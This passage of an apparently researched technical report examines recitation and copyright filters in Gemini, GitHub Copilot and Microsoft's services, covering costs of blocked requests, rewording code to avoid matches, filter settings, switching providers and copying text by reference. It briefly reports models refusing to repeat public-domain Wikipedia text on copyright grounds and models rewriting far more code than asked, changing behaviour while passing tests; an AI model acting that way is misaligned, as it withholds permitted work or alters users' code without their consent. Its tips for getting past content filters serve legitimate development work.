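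The same request would cost much more on some other models. The table uses Google's listed prices and assumes the same token count and stopping point for each model.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input and output | One blocked attempt | With three failed retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | $0.50 and $3.00 | $0.13 | $0.52 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December 2026 | $0.75 and $3.75 | $0.19 | $0.77 |
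| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | $4.00 and $18.00 | $1.03 | $4.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, from 1 December 2026 | $4.00 and $20.00 | $1.03 | $4.12 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview costs that much because Google doubles its input price for prompts over 200,000 tokens. If Daniel could answer the question from half the documents, the shorter prompt would cost about 26 cents instead of a dollar.

Caching can make retries cheaper. Google charges a tenth of the normal input price when it can reuse a prompt it has already processed. If all three retries on gemini-3-flash-preview reused the whole prompt, the four attempts would cost about 17 cents instead of 52. Where Google also charges for storing the prompt, an hour's storage would add about 26 cents, most of the saving. Five minutes' storage would add only about 2 cents.

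Fifty cents is little to spend on one legal question, but automatic retries can repeat the charge without anyone noticing. Many Gemini developers now pay in advance, with a minimum purchase of $5, which would cover 38 attempts at Daniel's request. When the balance reaches zero, Google stops every project on the same billing account until the customer adds credit, so one contract that is blocked every time could shut down the developer's other products. Developers can set a monthly spending cap for each project, but Google's billing data can lag by about ten minutes, and a fast loop can exceed the cap in that time. Limiting retries in the program itself is safer.

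### Paying for reasoning without an answer

Many newer models generate hidden reasoning before they start the answer, and Google bills it at the output price. Because the reasoning comes first, a block on the first sentence of an answer can come after the model has generated most of its output tokens.

The poster in the file-search case, whose prompt failed every time, was using a Gemini feature that finds relevant passages in uploaded documents. The poster noticed that the token count seemed high enough for a full answer, and the breakdown in the thread explains why:

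| Type of token | Count |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 24 |
| Tool use | 162 |
| Hidden reasoning | 584 |
| Answer | none listed |
| Total | 770 |

Reasoning accounted for 76% of the tokens, and the poster received no text. The post is undated and doesn't name the model. At gemini-3-flash-preview prices, used here only as an illustration, the request would have cost about 0.18 cents, 95% of it for reasoning. The same prompt would have cost about 0.01 cents on a model without hidden reasoning, if the block had come before any answer.

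The amounts are tiny, but they grow as questions get harder. A model that reasons for 20,000 tokens about a set of contracts would use 6 cents' worth of output on gemini-3-flash-preview, or 40 cents' worth on Gemini 4 Argon, before writing any text the user could read. The developer would probably pay for similar reasoning again on each retry. Daniel shortened the list of token counts in the post, so the 13 cents calculated above may leave out some reasoning.

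Developers can reduce this waste by lowering the thinking level for tasks that need little reasoning. A low level may work just as well for copying a clause or transcribing a clear page. Comparing two contracts may need more reasoning, so a low level could produce a worse answer when the request isn't blocked.

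## Does rewording a request to avoid a public-code match make code worse?

A blocked code request is often easier to work around than a blocked transcript, because many different programs can do the same job. But the reworded request may produce a program that does a slightly different job. There seems to be no study of how often this happens after a recitation block, but experiments on related tasks show how it can happen.

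### Why ordinary code matches

Some code has only a few sensible forms, and GitHub relies on this to demonstrate Copilot's matching feature. In the feature's documentation, GitHub tells developers to start typing a function called `fizzBuzz`, a beginners' exercise that replaces certain numbers in a sequence with words, because Copilot will typically suggest a common version that matches public code.

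Configuration files leave even less room for rewording. Maven, a Java build tool, reads a project's list of libraries from a file called pom.xml. The standard opening of that file, up to the end of the first project tag, has about 240 characters without whitespace, well over GitHub's limit of 150. Much of it consists of fixed web addresses that identify the file format. The library names are fixed too, because Maven looks them up exactly as written. Licence headers also have set wording, because they are legal notices.

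Before releasing Copilot to the public, GitHub studied such matches in 453,780 Python suggestions made to its employees during an internal trial (*GitHub Copilot research recitation*, 2021). The suggestions covered 396 user-weeks, each a calendar week in which one person used Copilot on Python code. An automatic filter kept each suggestion that shared a run of at least 60 "words" with the training code. Brackets and punctuation marks counted as words, so 60 came to about six lines. The filter ignored whitespace and included code the user had already typed.

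The filter kept 473 suggestions, about one in every 960. After removing near-duplicates, GitHub sorted the remaining 185 by hand. It set aside 144 as repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or common ways of doing a routine task, and considered the other 41 recitations, about one every ten user-weeks (95% confidence interval 7 to 13).

GitHub estimated that only about 17% of the matches the filter would flag in developers' daily work would be recitations. The rest would be real matches, but on code that hardly anyone would call a quotation. Even the 41 recitations were mostly widely copied text. All of them appeared in at least ten public files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. One was the GNU General Public License, which Copilot had suggested for an empty file and which appeared over 700,000 times in its training data.

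These figures reflect a 2021 model and the working habits of GitHub and Microsoft developers, and today's filter uses a different rule, so they are a weak basis for estimating how often Copilot blocks code now. But the study found that recitations were more likely near the start of a file, where Copilot had little of the developer's code to work from. This suggests that more context can reduce matches.

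### What blocked developers were told

When Copilot Chat blocks an answer in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's free code editor, it displays the message "the response matched public code so it was blocked. Please rephrase your prompt". In December 2024, Visual Studio Magazine reported that a related complaint about Copilot's "Responsible AI" message had more votes than any other open issue on Microsoft's feedback site for Visual Studio.

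Rephrasing helps little when the request already determines the answer. In *Response got filtered when tried to change a pom.xml*, showpune (2024) reported that the filter blocked a request to replace a project's Amazon storage libraries with Microsoft's. The prompt contained the whole file and named the libraries to add and remove. showpune couldn't turn off the filter because an organisation controlled the setting. Microsoft closed the report four weeks later as a duplicate.

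Asking for only the new lines might not have helped either. The first entry showpune wanted to add has about 180 characters without whitespace, and any public project using the same version of that library could contain it. Swapping two tags inside the entry would change the text slightly without changing the build, because Maven ignores their order. Swapping two whole entries is riskier, because if both depend on the same library, it can change which version of that library Maven picks.

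A post on GitHub's community forum, *Overcoming Content Filtering in GitHub Copilot*, offers six ways to reword a request. It is undated, but a reply mentions GPT-4.1, so the discussion ran until at least 2025. The poster said that blocks affected less than 1% of their chat conversations, usually when they had asked for something generic. Pasting in only an error message could also cause a block, because so many people had seen the same error.

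Three of the tips make the answer shorter. The developer can ask for one piece at a time, for only the changed lines, or for pseudocode. The first two are fairly safe because they leave most of the existing program unchanged. With pseudocode, the developer or the model still has to write the real code and may introduce mistakes.

Two other tips give Copilot more information, such as the library version, the edge cases to test, or an example of the project's existing tests. These could improve the code as well as avoid a match. The last tip is to ask for unique code, with a line such as "Please make the tests unique to this codebase". The model might use the project's own names and rules, as the poster intended, or it might replace a standard method with an unusual one for no good reason.

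Copilot blocked one user's request to wrap some code in an `if` statement on an unfamiliar platform. A JetBrains tool completed the task with the same prompt. The user objected that people new to a language are the most likely to ask common questions, so Copilot's filter may withhold the answers they need most. Another user reported that the filter blocked a prompt with GPT-4.1 but not with an earlier model.

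Gemini users have had similar trouble. *No response due to RECITATION finishReason* describes a developer's attempt to build an agent on gemini-1.5-pro-preview-0409 that would refactor users' code, which means improving its structure without changing what it does. Google's filter repeatedly blocked the results and cited an outside source. Turning off response validation in Google's code library made no difference. A careful refactoring of a well-known public file will keep much of the original text, so it may be more likely to match than a careless one.

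In *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION*, the developer whose request for a PHP function was blocked got an answer by pasting the same prompt into the Gemini website. The website may have used a different model or filter, or the second attempt may have produced different code. The prompt specified a table called "users" and the type and length of each field, which left little room for variation.

Changing one of those details could cause trouble later. Suppose the model shortened the password field from 255 characters to 50. The function would still create the table, and a quick test with a short, unhashed password would work. But PHP's default password hashes are 60 characters long, so the database would reject or truncate every hash.

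### A midpoint that hangs

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by checking the middle element and discarding the half that can't contain the value. It repeats this until it finds the value or has nothing left to check. A standard version in Java looks like this:

```java
static int find(int[] a, int key) {
    int low = 0;
    int high = a.length - 1;
    while (low <= high) {
        int mid = (low + high) >>> 1;
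        if (a[mid] < key) low = mid + 1;
        else if (a[mid] > key) high = mid - 1;
        else return mid;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

The variables `low` and `high` mark the ends of the part still under search, and `>>> 1` halves their sum. This method has 174 characters without whitespace, so an exact copy is long enough to trigger GitHub's filter. Rewriting only the midpoint calculation would leave about 80 matching characters on each side, too few to trigger an exact 150-character check, but GitHub's policy also covers near matches.

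A model asked for something less common might replace the calculation with `low / 2 + high / 2`. This can give the wrong midpoint because Java drops the fraction each time it divides whole numbers. If `low` and `high` are both 1, each half becomes 0, so the midpoint is 0 instead of 1. A programmer might still prefer this version because it looks reasonable and keeps the numbers small.

Suppose the list is 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, in positions 0 to 4. The new version finds 10, 30, 40 and 50, and correctly reports that 5 and 60 are missing. A search for 20 goes wrong:

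1. The midpoint is 2, where the value is 30. That is too high, so `high` becomes 1.
2. The midpoint is 0, where the value is 10. That is too low, so `low` becomes 1.
3. Both ends are now 1, but the midpoint is 0 again. The value is still 10, so `low` stays at 1.

The program repeats the third step forever. Six sensible checks would pass, and the program would hang on the seventh.

| Change to the standard version | Effect |
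|---|---|
| New names for `low`, `high` and `mid` throughout | None |
| New line breaks or indentation | None, but the filter ignores whitespace |
| `low + (high - low) / 2` | None |
| `low / 2 + high / 2 + (low & high & 1)` | None, but the line is harder to read |
| `low / 2 + high / 2` | Some searches never finish |
| `(low + high) / 2` | Some searches crash in lists of about a billion elements or more |

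New names are enough to get past a check for exact matches, so a developer can ask the model to change the names and keep every calculation and condition the same.

The crash in the last row comes from a famous bug. In a list of 1.5 billion elements, a search that moves to the upper half adds 750,000,000 and 1,499,999,999. The sum is too large for Java's ordinary integers, so it wraps to a negative number and the program tries to read a position that doesn't exist. Few casual tests would catch this, since the list alone would take about 6 gigabytes of memory.

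For years, this faulty version was the common one. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that the bug went undetected for about two decades in a well-known programming book and for about nine years in Java's own library, where Bloch had written the search. So a common implementation can be wrong, and asking for something different could occasionally avoid a shared mistake. But a newly invented variant hasn't been used by the many people who might find bugs in common code. Even Bloch's suggested fix for C was faulty, and Bloch corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed out the problem.

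Changing names or layout can also break code. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a loop. Renaming a function breaks any other file that still calls it by its old name. Even tools built for such changes can introduce errors. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) used 226 bugs, collected over more than a decade, from the automatic refactoring features of three widely used Java editors.

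### What experiments on rewritten code show

The closest experiment blocked matching text while a model was writing. In *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter code model StarCoder until it had memorised a set of programming solutions. They then used MemFree to block any copied run of ten tokens. On new problems from the same collection, APPS, the share solved on the first attempt fell from 42% or 43% to 32%. On two collections of shorter problems, it fell by three to five percentage points.

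In one example, MemFree changed a variable's name partway through and caused a syntax error. In another, it changed the program's logic, so the code ran but gave the wrong output. Both can happen because MemFree blocks the token the model would otherwise produce, even if the code won't work without it. Rewording a prompt should usually do less damage, because the model can generate a whole new answer from the start and Copilot's filter allows much longer matches.

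Abad and colleagues also showed that avoiding copied text need not make code worse. Their own method blends two models trained on separate material, so that neither can reproduce its training data on its own. It solved 47% of the APPS problems. On another set of Python tasks, it removed nearly all the copying that a plagiarism detector could find. The detector still rated MemFree's output as almost entirely copied, because MemFree had broken up the exact matches without producing substantially different programs.

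Asking for an unusual method can also reduce accuracy. *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a late-2023 version of GPT-4 on 199 easy problems from the contest site Codeforces, then banned techniques such as loops, adding one ban at a time. The model solved 16.1% of the problems on the first attempt without a ban, 11.6% with one ban, and 2.1% with five, although only 97 of the problems had that many bans. Current models are far better at such problems, so only the direction of the change is likely to carry over.

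Models sometimes use a method they were told to avoid. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models broke 8.1% of bans on a particular implementation and 10.5% of bans on a styling method or dependency. They almost never broke ordinary instructions, such as which programming language to use. In 36 of the 47 failures, the code followed the model's default pattern. A developer who asks Copilot to avoid the standard solution may therefore get it again and be blocked again.

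Other researchers have asked models to rewrite working code without changing its behaviour. *Galapagos* (2024) reports that 170 of 600 rewritten functions were verifiably equivalent to the originals. Some of the other 430 may also have been correct, because a checker can't always prove that a correct program is correct. In *From Human to Machine Refactoring* (2026), Python classes refactored by GPT-4o passed 84.4% of their tests on average.

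In *RefactorAssist*, Cordeiro, Noei and Zou (2026) tested how well language models refactor code from ten Java projects. The median share of rewrites that passed all their tests ranged from 66.1% for StarCoder2 to 80.8% for GPT-4o. In a sample of 300 failures, 15.3% came from wrong or inconsistent renaming, 13.7% from added functions or variables, and 9% from edge cases the new code didn't handle. Many of the other failures were incomplete code or syntax errors, which usually show up as soon as someone tries to run the program.

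Running the tests and returning the errors to the model repaired most of these failures. Cordeiro and colleagues first restored missing imports and brackets automatically, which raised StarCoder2's overall pass rate from 68.4% to 80.3%. Up to ten rounds of repair then raised it to 93.4%. A developer could do the same after a filter forces a rewrite, although each repaired version might trigger another block.

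### Changes that pass the tests

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python programs and asked models to fix them. No repair needed changes to more than two lines. In one case, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 to fix a bug that needed a one-line change. Both its version and the one-line fix passed all five tests.

Zhu and colleagues then examined 530 especially large rewrites by five leading models, all of which had passed their tests. Of these, 34.7% changed the program's outputs, its side effects or how it modified its input data. GPT-5.5 labelled the rewrites, and five other models applied the same categories consistently. The figure covers only the largest rewrites, and the models were fixing bugs rather than avoiding a filter, but it is still a reason to compare the old and new code line by line when a model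 has rewritten a whole function.

When Zhu and colleagues told models to "keep as much of the original code as possible", unnecessary changes fell from about 19.5% of the code's tokens to 13.1%, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. The models made fewer unnecessary changes in all 50 combinations of model and settings, and repaired more programs in 40 of them.

A request for unique code encourages the model to change more of the original, though Zhu and colleagues didn't test such a request. But if the model returns the whole file, the preservation instruction keeps more text that might trigger a filter. Also asking for only the changed lines avoids much of this problem, because the model doesn't have to reproduce the rest of the file.

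Raising the temperature, as Google suggests after a recitation stop, may also lead the model to make edits the developer didn't request. In *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a 2026 forum post, one user complained that the model made many such edits at the default temperature of 1.0. When asked for a small change, it removed logic and logging, moved parts of the interface and introduced bugs. The user reported far better results at 0.3.

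The user gave no counts or sample code, so this is one person's impression, and it doesn't involve a recitation block. On newer Gemini models where the temperature setting has no effect, developers can still tell the model to preserve the original code. Zhu and colleagues found that this instruction still helped at a temperature of 1.

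## Can the filter be switched off, or avoided by changing provider?

Copilot users can let matching code through, and companies that build on Microsoft's models can have matches reported instead of blocked. Google offers no such setting for Gemini. With either Microsoft setting, the developer receives exactly what the model wrote, but the customer can lose the provider's help in a copyright lawsuit. A developer can also move to another provider, but its models will make different errors and its service may have its own filters.

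### Allowing matching code in Copilot

Individual Copilot users decide in their personal settings whether to allow suggestions that match public code. An organisation can make that decision for its members, which is why showpune couldn't turn off the filter that blocked changes to a pom.xml file. If matches are allowed, a feature called code referencing shows where else the code appears. GitHub also shows references in Copilot products that have no blocking mode.

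Copilot Chat adds a link below its answer that opens a list of matching files and their licences. For inline suggestions, which appear as the developer types, Copilot logs the reference only after the developer accepts the suggestion. A developer who never opens the log could use the code without seeing its licence. GitHub doesn't check code that developers write themselves, or suggestions they have altered.

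GitHub's sample log for the `fizzBuzz` exercise lists two matching files. One has the GPL-3.0 licence, which generally requires anyone who distributes a program containing the code to offer the whole program's source code on the same terms. The other is labelled NOASSERTION, which means GitHub found no licence. Code without a licence is normally still under copyright, so the label doesn't give permission to copy it. The suggestion may not have come from either file, because so many programmers write this exercise the same way.

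GitHub leaves the developer to decide whether to credit the source or remove the code. A company could easily delete a `fizzBuzz` function with an awkward licence, but it can't delete the standard opening of a pom.xml file, because Maven needs it. Some references are also broken, because GitHub's index can include files that their owners have moved or deleted.

Checking the references shouldn't take long, because GitHub says matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. If 20 developers each accept 50 suggestions a day, and accepted suggestions match no more often than others, the team would have fewer than ten references a day to check.

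### Microsoft's two modes

A developer on Microsoft's service can set each protected material check to filter mode, which blocks a match, or annotate mode, which reports it and lets the answer through. In annotate mode, the code check returns one public repository containing the code, along with its licence. Microsoft strongly recommends showing that citation to users. The text check reports only that it found a match, so a music archive couldn't tell whether the match was with a nineteenth-century lyric or a modern version still under copyright.

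Developers can apply different filter settings to different deployments (separately configured copies of a model). A library could use annotate mode to transcribe old songbooks and filter mode for its public chatbot. Microsoft lets answers through unchecked if the filtering system is down or too slow, and adds an error message to the response. A program that relies on the filter should check for that message.

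### No switch for Gemini

In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, the website owner Halas had output blocked for matching their own pages, although a translation wouldn't normally match its original. The site may already have had pages in the target language, or Halas may have been asking for light edits that kept most of the wording. If the translation already existed, a program could have reused it instead of generating it again.

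Adjusting the safety settings is unlikely to prevent recitation blocks. The reply to Halas included this suggestion, but also the statement that there was "no way to bypass the behavior". According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, developers can adjust the thresholds for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. RECITATION comes from a separate citation filter, and Google lists no threshold for it. From Gemini 2.5 Flash on, the four adjustable filters are already off by default.

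Google also sells Gemini to businesses through a Google Cloud platform, formerly Vertex AI and now the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Developers can't switch the filter off there either. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* lists recitation under "non-configurable filters", together with child sexual abuse material. In the undated thread *Finish reason RECITATION*, one developer asked whether Vertex AI behaved differently, and another replied that they had got the same error there. The rights holders who asked for a whitelist in *Encountering the finishReason* posted on Google's cloud forum, so they may have been using that platform too.

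Google says it doesn't update the adjustable filters for a model version it has already released, but it doesn't say the same about the citation filter. An update to that filter could explain why Martin_Phee's blocks began suddenly even though the prompt and the numbered model version hadn't changed.

Google has an option between blocking a match and ignoring it, which is to cite the source. Google says Gemini does this when it quotes extensively from a web page. Copilot and Microsoft customers can choose to receive matching code with its source, but Gemini API customers can't.

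### Who bears the legal risk

Microsoft's indemnity, the Customer Copyright Commitment, has different conditions for code and text on Azure OpenAI, the company's cloud service for OpenAI's models. An application that generates or transforms code must have the code check on, in either annotate or filter mode. In annotate mode, the customer must also comply with any licence Microsoft cites for the disputed code. An application for journalism, writing assistance or other open-ended writing must have the text check in filter mode, so a customer who switches it to annotate mode loses the indemnity.

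An application that only transcribes documents might not have to meet the text condition. Microsoft bases the conditions on an application's main intended uses and adds none for "all other use cases", but it doesn't say which category transcription falls under. The requirements are also cumulative, so if the library's songbook transcriber and chatbot were parts of one product, giving each its own deployment might not be enough to keep the protection.

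Azure OpenAI customers must also instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement, test their application for copied third-party content and keep the results. A customer that asks Microsoft to defend a claim must show that it met all the relevant conditions. The instruction to avoid infringement could lead the model to refuse to copy public-domain text. Dai and colleagues found that GPT models sometimes cited copyright when refusing to repeat Wikipedia pages, even without such an instruction.

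GitHub has loosened its conditions for protecting customers. According to its *Updates to Customer Terms*, in June 2023 it stopped requiring customers to use all of Copilot's filtering features and instead required them to set the public-code filter to block. In September 2024, it dropped that requirement too and referred customers to Microsoft's list, which lets them either block matches or comply with the cited licences. On a promotional page, GitHub promises protection to customers who have enabled the filter and doesn't mention the licence option.

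Which contract applies depends on when the customer bought Copilot and from whom. GitHub's *Customer Terms* has archived terms for business licences bought directly from GitHub before 5 March 2026, and new terms for generative AI services. GitHub says the new terms include the old commitments and cover new subscriptions and renewals. Customers who bought through Microsoft have a Microsoft agreement instead.

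The archived terms don't promise every Copilot user a legal defence. *Third Party Claims Defense Applies to Copilot*, from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, quotes a clause that begins "If your Agreement provides for the defense of third party claims". ConductAtlas' *GitHub Copilot Product Terms* quotes a clause under which users "retain all responsibility" for the suggestions they include in their code. A freelancer on a personal plan would therefore need to check their own agreement before relying on GitHub for a defence. In an older FAQ, Microsoft excludes free and consumer products, including those called Copilot, from its own promise of a defence.

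Google Cloud announced in 2023 that it would cover copyright claims over generated output if the customer followed responsible AI practices. Gemini customers can't turn off the recitation check, so they can't lose this protection that way. In its April list of covered services, Google Cloud (2026) included the enterprise platform's API only when used with generally available versions of Gemini, so a preview model, such as the one in Daniel's legal assistant, wouldn't qualify. Google also leaves customers responsible for following the licence of any code that Gemini cites.

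| Service | Can the customer let matches through? | What the customer learns about a match | Legal protection if matches go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Yes, unless the organisation forbids it | Matching files and any licences found | Available to covered customers who comply with the cited licences |
| Microsoft code check | Yes | One example source and its licence | Kept if the customer complies with the cited licence and meets the other conditions |
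| Microsoft text check | Yes | Only that there was a match | Lost for open-ended writing |
| Gemini API | No | Sometimes a source | Not applicable |

Losing legal protection matters little for text that the user clearly has the right to copy. A library transcribing a book from 1790 is unlikely to face a copyright claim over the original text. Allowing matching code throughout a commercial product is riskier, because the company may not know where the code came from. Halas might gladly have given up the protection to work on their own pages without interruption, but Google doesn't offer that choice.

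### Exchanging one filter for another

Another provider may accept a request that the first one blocked. One Copilot user reported that a JetBrains tool completed a task Copilot had blocked, using the same prompt. But models differ in how often they refuse to repeat a text, so a developer who changes provider to escape a recitation block may get more refusals.

A new provider may also filter on different grounds. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tested six models on a guessing game. One copy of a model read a set of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and asked yes-or-no questions to work out which paragraph another copy had. The largest sets contained 1,024 paragraphs, about 126,000 tokens.

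Two Chinese providers rejected some of these prompts. Z.ai (GLM-5.3) rejected every prompt containing the largest set as "potentially unsafe or sensitive content", and Moonshot (Kimi K3) rejected prompts with 512 or 1,024 paragraphs as "high risk". The error messages didn't identify which paragraph had caused the rejection.

Potash searched for the cause of the block by repeatedly halving the set of paragraphs and resending the prompt, which was cheap because rejected requests were free. Moonshot's filter was inconsistent and blocked one prompt ten times in a row after passing it twice. Potash therefore accepted a single rejection as reliable but required three passes in a row before treating a group of paragraphs as safe. The search on Moonshot took 105 requests.

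The search on Moonshot identified three paragraphs: one about a class of Taiwanese navy frigates, one about a Chinese intellectual whom the authorities had purged, and one about Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist whom they had detained. The search on Z.ai stopped after finding the paragraph about Cheng, so the other two might also have caused rejections there.

The services rejected these prompts before the models wrote anything, so these weren't recitation blocks. The subjects apparently triggered the rejections, though even that is uncertain for the paragraph about Cheng. Z.ai accepted the paragraph after Potash deleted one sentence, but that sentence mentioned both the detention and an accusation of soliciting prostitutes, and either could have triggered the filter.

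Potash replaced the three paragraphs with others and continued the experiment. An archive can't replace its documents, so the same rejections would leave gaps in its collection. Smaller requests would limit the loss, as they do with recitation blocks. If three in every 1,024 paragraphs trigger a rejection, a request with 100 random paragraphs has about a one-in-four chance of containing at least one of them. An archive of modern Chinese history would probably have many more rejections, and a collection of old English cookbooks might have none.

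### What else changes with the provider

A program written for one provider may misread another's responses. Potash's program checked for `max_tokens`, the value Anthropic returns when an answer reaches the length limit. Gemini returns the value in capitals, so the program accepted unfinished answers as complete. This affected 96 requests in 33 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 68 games, including all eight games with 1,024 paragraphs. The model lost all eight, but won six of them after Potash corrected the check and lowered its reasoning level so that its answers fitted within the limit.

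A recitation check can fail in the same way. A program that looks for RECITATION won't recognise `content_filter`, Microsoft's equivalent, if its developer moves it to Microsoft's service. It's safer for a program to treat any unrecognised finish reason as a failure.

Changing provider may not restore control over temperature either. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, like Gemini 3.8 Flash, rejected or ignored that setting in Potash's tests.

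The cost of running the same 68 games also varied by model, from $16.26 on GLM-5.3 to $21.35 on Gemini 3.8 Flash and $120.60 on GPT-5.6 Sol. Caching accounts for some of the variation. In each of the largest games, which sent nearly the same long prompt 11 times, Google reused about 1.3 million tokens from its cache, while OpenAI reused about 127,000. A developer who asks many questions about one long document should test caching on the new service before estimating the bill.

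### Different models, different errors

Accuracy can differ even between models from the same company. In *Gemini OCR Model Comparison Test*, a developer asked four Gemini models to transcribe the text in three video-game screenshots exactly as it appeared. Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite made no errors, while the newer 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite made errors on every screenshot. The page is undated, but the file name of one screenshot suggests July 2025.

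In the Spanish screenshot, a character greets a writer called Wake. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the name to "Walker" and altered a verb, for a character error rate of about 5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept the name but left out the sentence "Es un placer" ("It's a pleasure"), which raised its error rate to about 12%, although the shortened speech still reads naturally.

The Czech example is closer to the problem with old books. Both 2.5 models changed "váženýho", a colloquial form of the word for "respected", to the standard "váženého". A model that does this to Czech dialogue may also modernise old English spellings, even when told not to correct anything.

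Three short examples are too few to rank the models. A model that made an error on 63% of such screenshots would still get three in a row right 5% of the time. The developer says more extensive testing found the same pattern, but shares only these results. All four models are also old by late 2026. The comparison is mainly a warning that a newer model can be less accurate on a particular task.

General rankings may not predict performance on a particular task either. Claude Opus 5 won only 28 of its 68 games in Potash's experiment, the fewest of the six models, although it ranks at or near the top of published leaderboards. The experiment tested guessing games rather than transcription, so a developer choosing a model to transcribe books should test it on pages from those books.

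A developer may do better to use the second model only for blocked pages. Suppose the first model's character error rate is 0.5%, the second's is 2%, and the first service blocks one page in 50. If the blocked pages are no harder to read than the rest, sending only those to the second model gives an overall error rate of 0.53%, compared with 2% for sending it every page. If the developer records which model transcribed each page, a proofreader can check the second model's pages more carefully.

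### Running a model locally

Anyone can download the weights (the numbers learned in training) of an open-weight model, such as one of Google's Gemma models. If a developer runs the model on their own computer, the output doesn't go through a provider's service, so no service filter can return a RECITATION stop. The model can still refuse a request, because a tendency to refuse comes from its training.

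Running the model locally also gives developers back some of the control they lost with Gemini. They can usually set the temperature to 0, and the model won't change unless they replace it. This would suit an archive that wants to process thousands of pages the same way over several months.

The main drawback of running a model locally is the hardware it needs, and accuracy may also be lower. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 gigabytes of memory, which a powerful home computer can provide. A model with a trillion weights needs about two terabytes, so most individuals would have to use a smaller one. A small general-purpose model may make more mistakes on faded type or unusual handwriting, though a dedicated text-recognition model might do better.

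The developer also becomes responsible for detecting copied material. This matters little when the model transcribes a public-domain book, where copying is the purpose, but more when it writes new code. Google found in tests that Gemma could reproduce some of its training data, and a local model has no code referencing unless the developer adds it. The developer can send generated code directly to Microsoft's code check.

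## How can exact wording be kept or checked?

The surest way to keep exact wording is to have the model select the passage and an ordinary program copy it, because the model can't misquote text it doesn't generate. For scans and recordings, the developer first has to make a transcript and check it.

### Copying by reference

Take an invented contract with three clauses. Before sending it to the model, the developer's program splits the contract at its paragraph breaks, numbers the clauses and keeps its own copy:

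> 1. The Buyer shall pay each invoice within 30 days of its date.
> 2. The Buyer shall give written notice of any defect within 14 days of receipt.
> 3. Either party may end this contract on 60 days' written notice.

The buyer asks how long they have to report a fault. The program sends the question with the numbered clauses and tells the model to return only the numbers of the relevant ones. The model returns "2", and the program checks that clause 2 exists and displays it from its own copy. The wording can't change from "receipt" to "dispatch", as it did in the paraphrased clause earlier, and a recitation filter has only a single digit to compare with its index.

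The model can still choose the wrong clause. If it returned 3, the buyer would see an exact copy of a clause about something else and could mistake its 60-day period for the answer. The program can reject a number that doesn't exist, such as 7, but it can't detect that 3 is wrong.

The method also works for summaries. An assistant like Daniel's could summarize in its own words and put a clause number after each statement, and the program could show the original clause alongside. The filter would still check the summary, which would no longer need long quotations.

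Numbered sentences allow finer selection than numbered clauses, but they don't help when the developer needs part of a sentence, as *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) points out. Asking a model for character positions is unreliable because it has no direct way to look up a position in the text. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) calls such positions "informed guesses". It suggests writing numbers into the text, as in the example, but warns that the numbers interrupt the prose and may make the model perform worse.

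A developer who needs only part of a sentence can ask the model for the sentence's number and the first and last few words of that part. The program then copies everything from the first of those words through the last. This fails if those words occur twice in the sentence, so the program should check for that.

### A ready-made citation feature

Anthropic offers copying by reference in its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the developer turns the feature on for each document in a request, and the service splits the text into sentences. Claude's answer comes with citations, each containing the source passage and its location, which is a pair of character positions for plain text and a page range for PDFs. Developers can also supply their own blocks, such as one per contract clause, and get block numbers back.

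Anthropic's sample document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When the developer asks for the colour of the grass, the answer "green" comes with a citation to characters 0 to 20, which cover the first sentence and the space after it. The model produces the citation in a standard internal format, and the service converts it into the passage and its location. Anthropic doesn't charge for the passage as output.

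The rest of the answer is ordinary generated text, and the model could still put inexact words in quotation marks there. A program that needs exact quotations should take them only from the citation's `cited_text` field.

Developers who want structured data may get few citations or none if they ask for nothing but JSON. Anthropic recommends asking for one line per field and converting the lines afterwards, but even then it doesn't guarantee a citation for every field. The citations feature can't cite a scanned PDF that has no extractable text.

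### Edits and licence files

The same idea works for code. The model can return a diff, which lists the lines to remove and add, and a program can apply it to the original file, leaving all other lines exactly as they were. The added lines can still match public code, as the library entry in showpune's pom.xml might have.

In *Copy-as-Decode*, Liu (2026) compared several output formats using edits with known correct results. For 31 edits to prose documents, returning the whole document took an average of 695 tokens. A standard diff with line numbers took 67. Liu's own format, in which the model gives the line ranges to keep and writes out only the new lines, took 45.

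Search-and-replace edits, in which the model quotes the old text and supplies its replacement, were about as short but less reliable. Of 97 edits to prose and code, 11 went wrong because the old text occurred more than once and the program changed the first occurrence. The formats with line numbers had no such failures.

Line numbers have to be exactly right. With correct numbers, Liu's program reproduced the intended result in all 482 cases of a larger test. When Liu randomly shifted the start and end of each copied range by up to one line, it did so in only 15% of cases. A developer can catch many of these errors by asking the model for the first few words of each range along with its line numbers, and having the program reject the edit if the words don't match the file.

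A program can create a licence file without a model by copying the official text from a folder and filling in the year and the owner's name where the licence leaves room for them. At most, the model has to choose which licence to copy.

### Scanned pages

A PDF may already have a text layer, meaning stored characters that a program can extract, so it's worth checking for one before running any recognition software. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues, 2026) tested text extraction on Spanish works about the Visigoths, measuring accuracy as 100% minus the character error rate. The free tool PyMuPDF reached 97.5% on PDFs made on a computer and 57.3% on pages with several columns, where it often put the text in the wrong order. It returned nothing on scans without a text layer.

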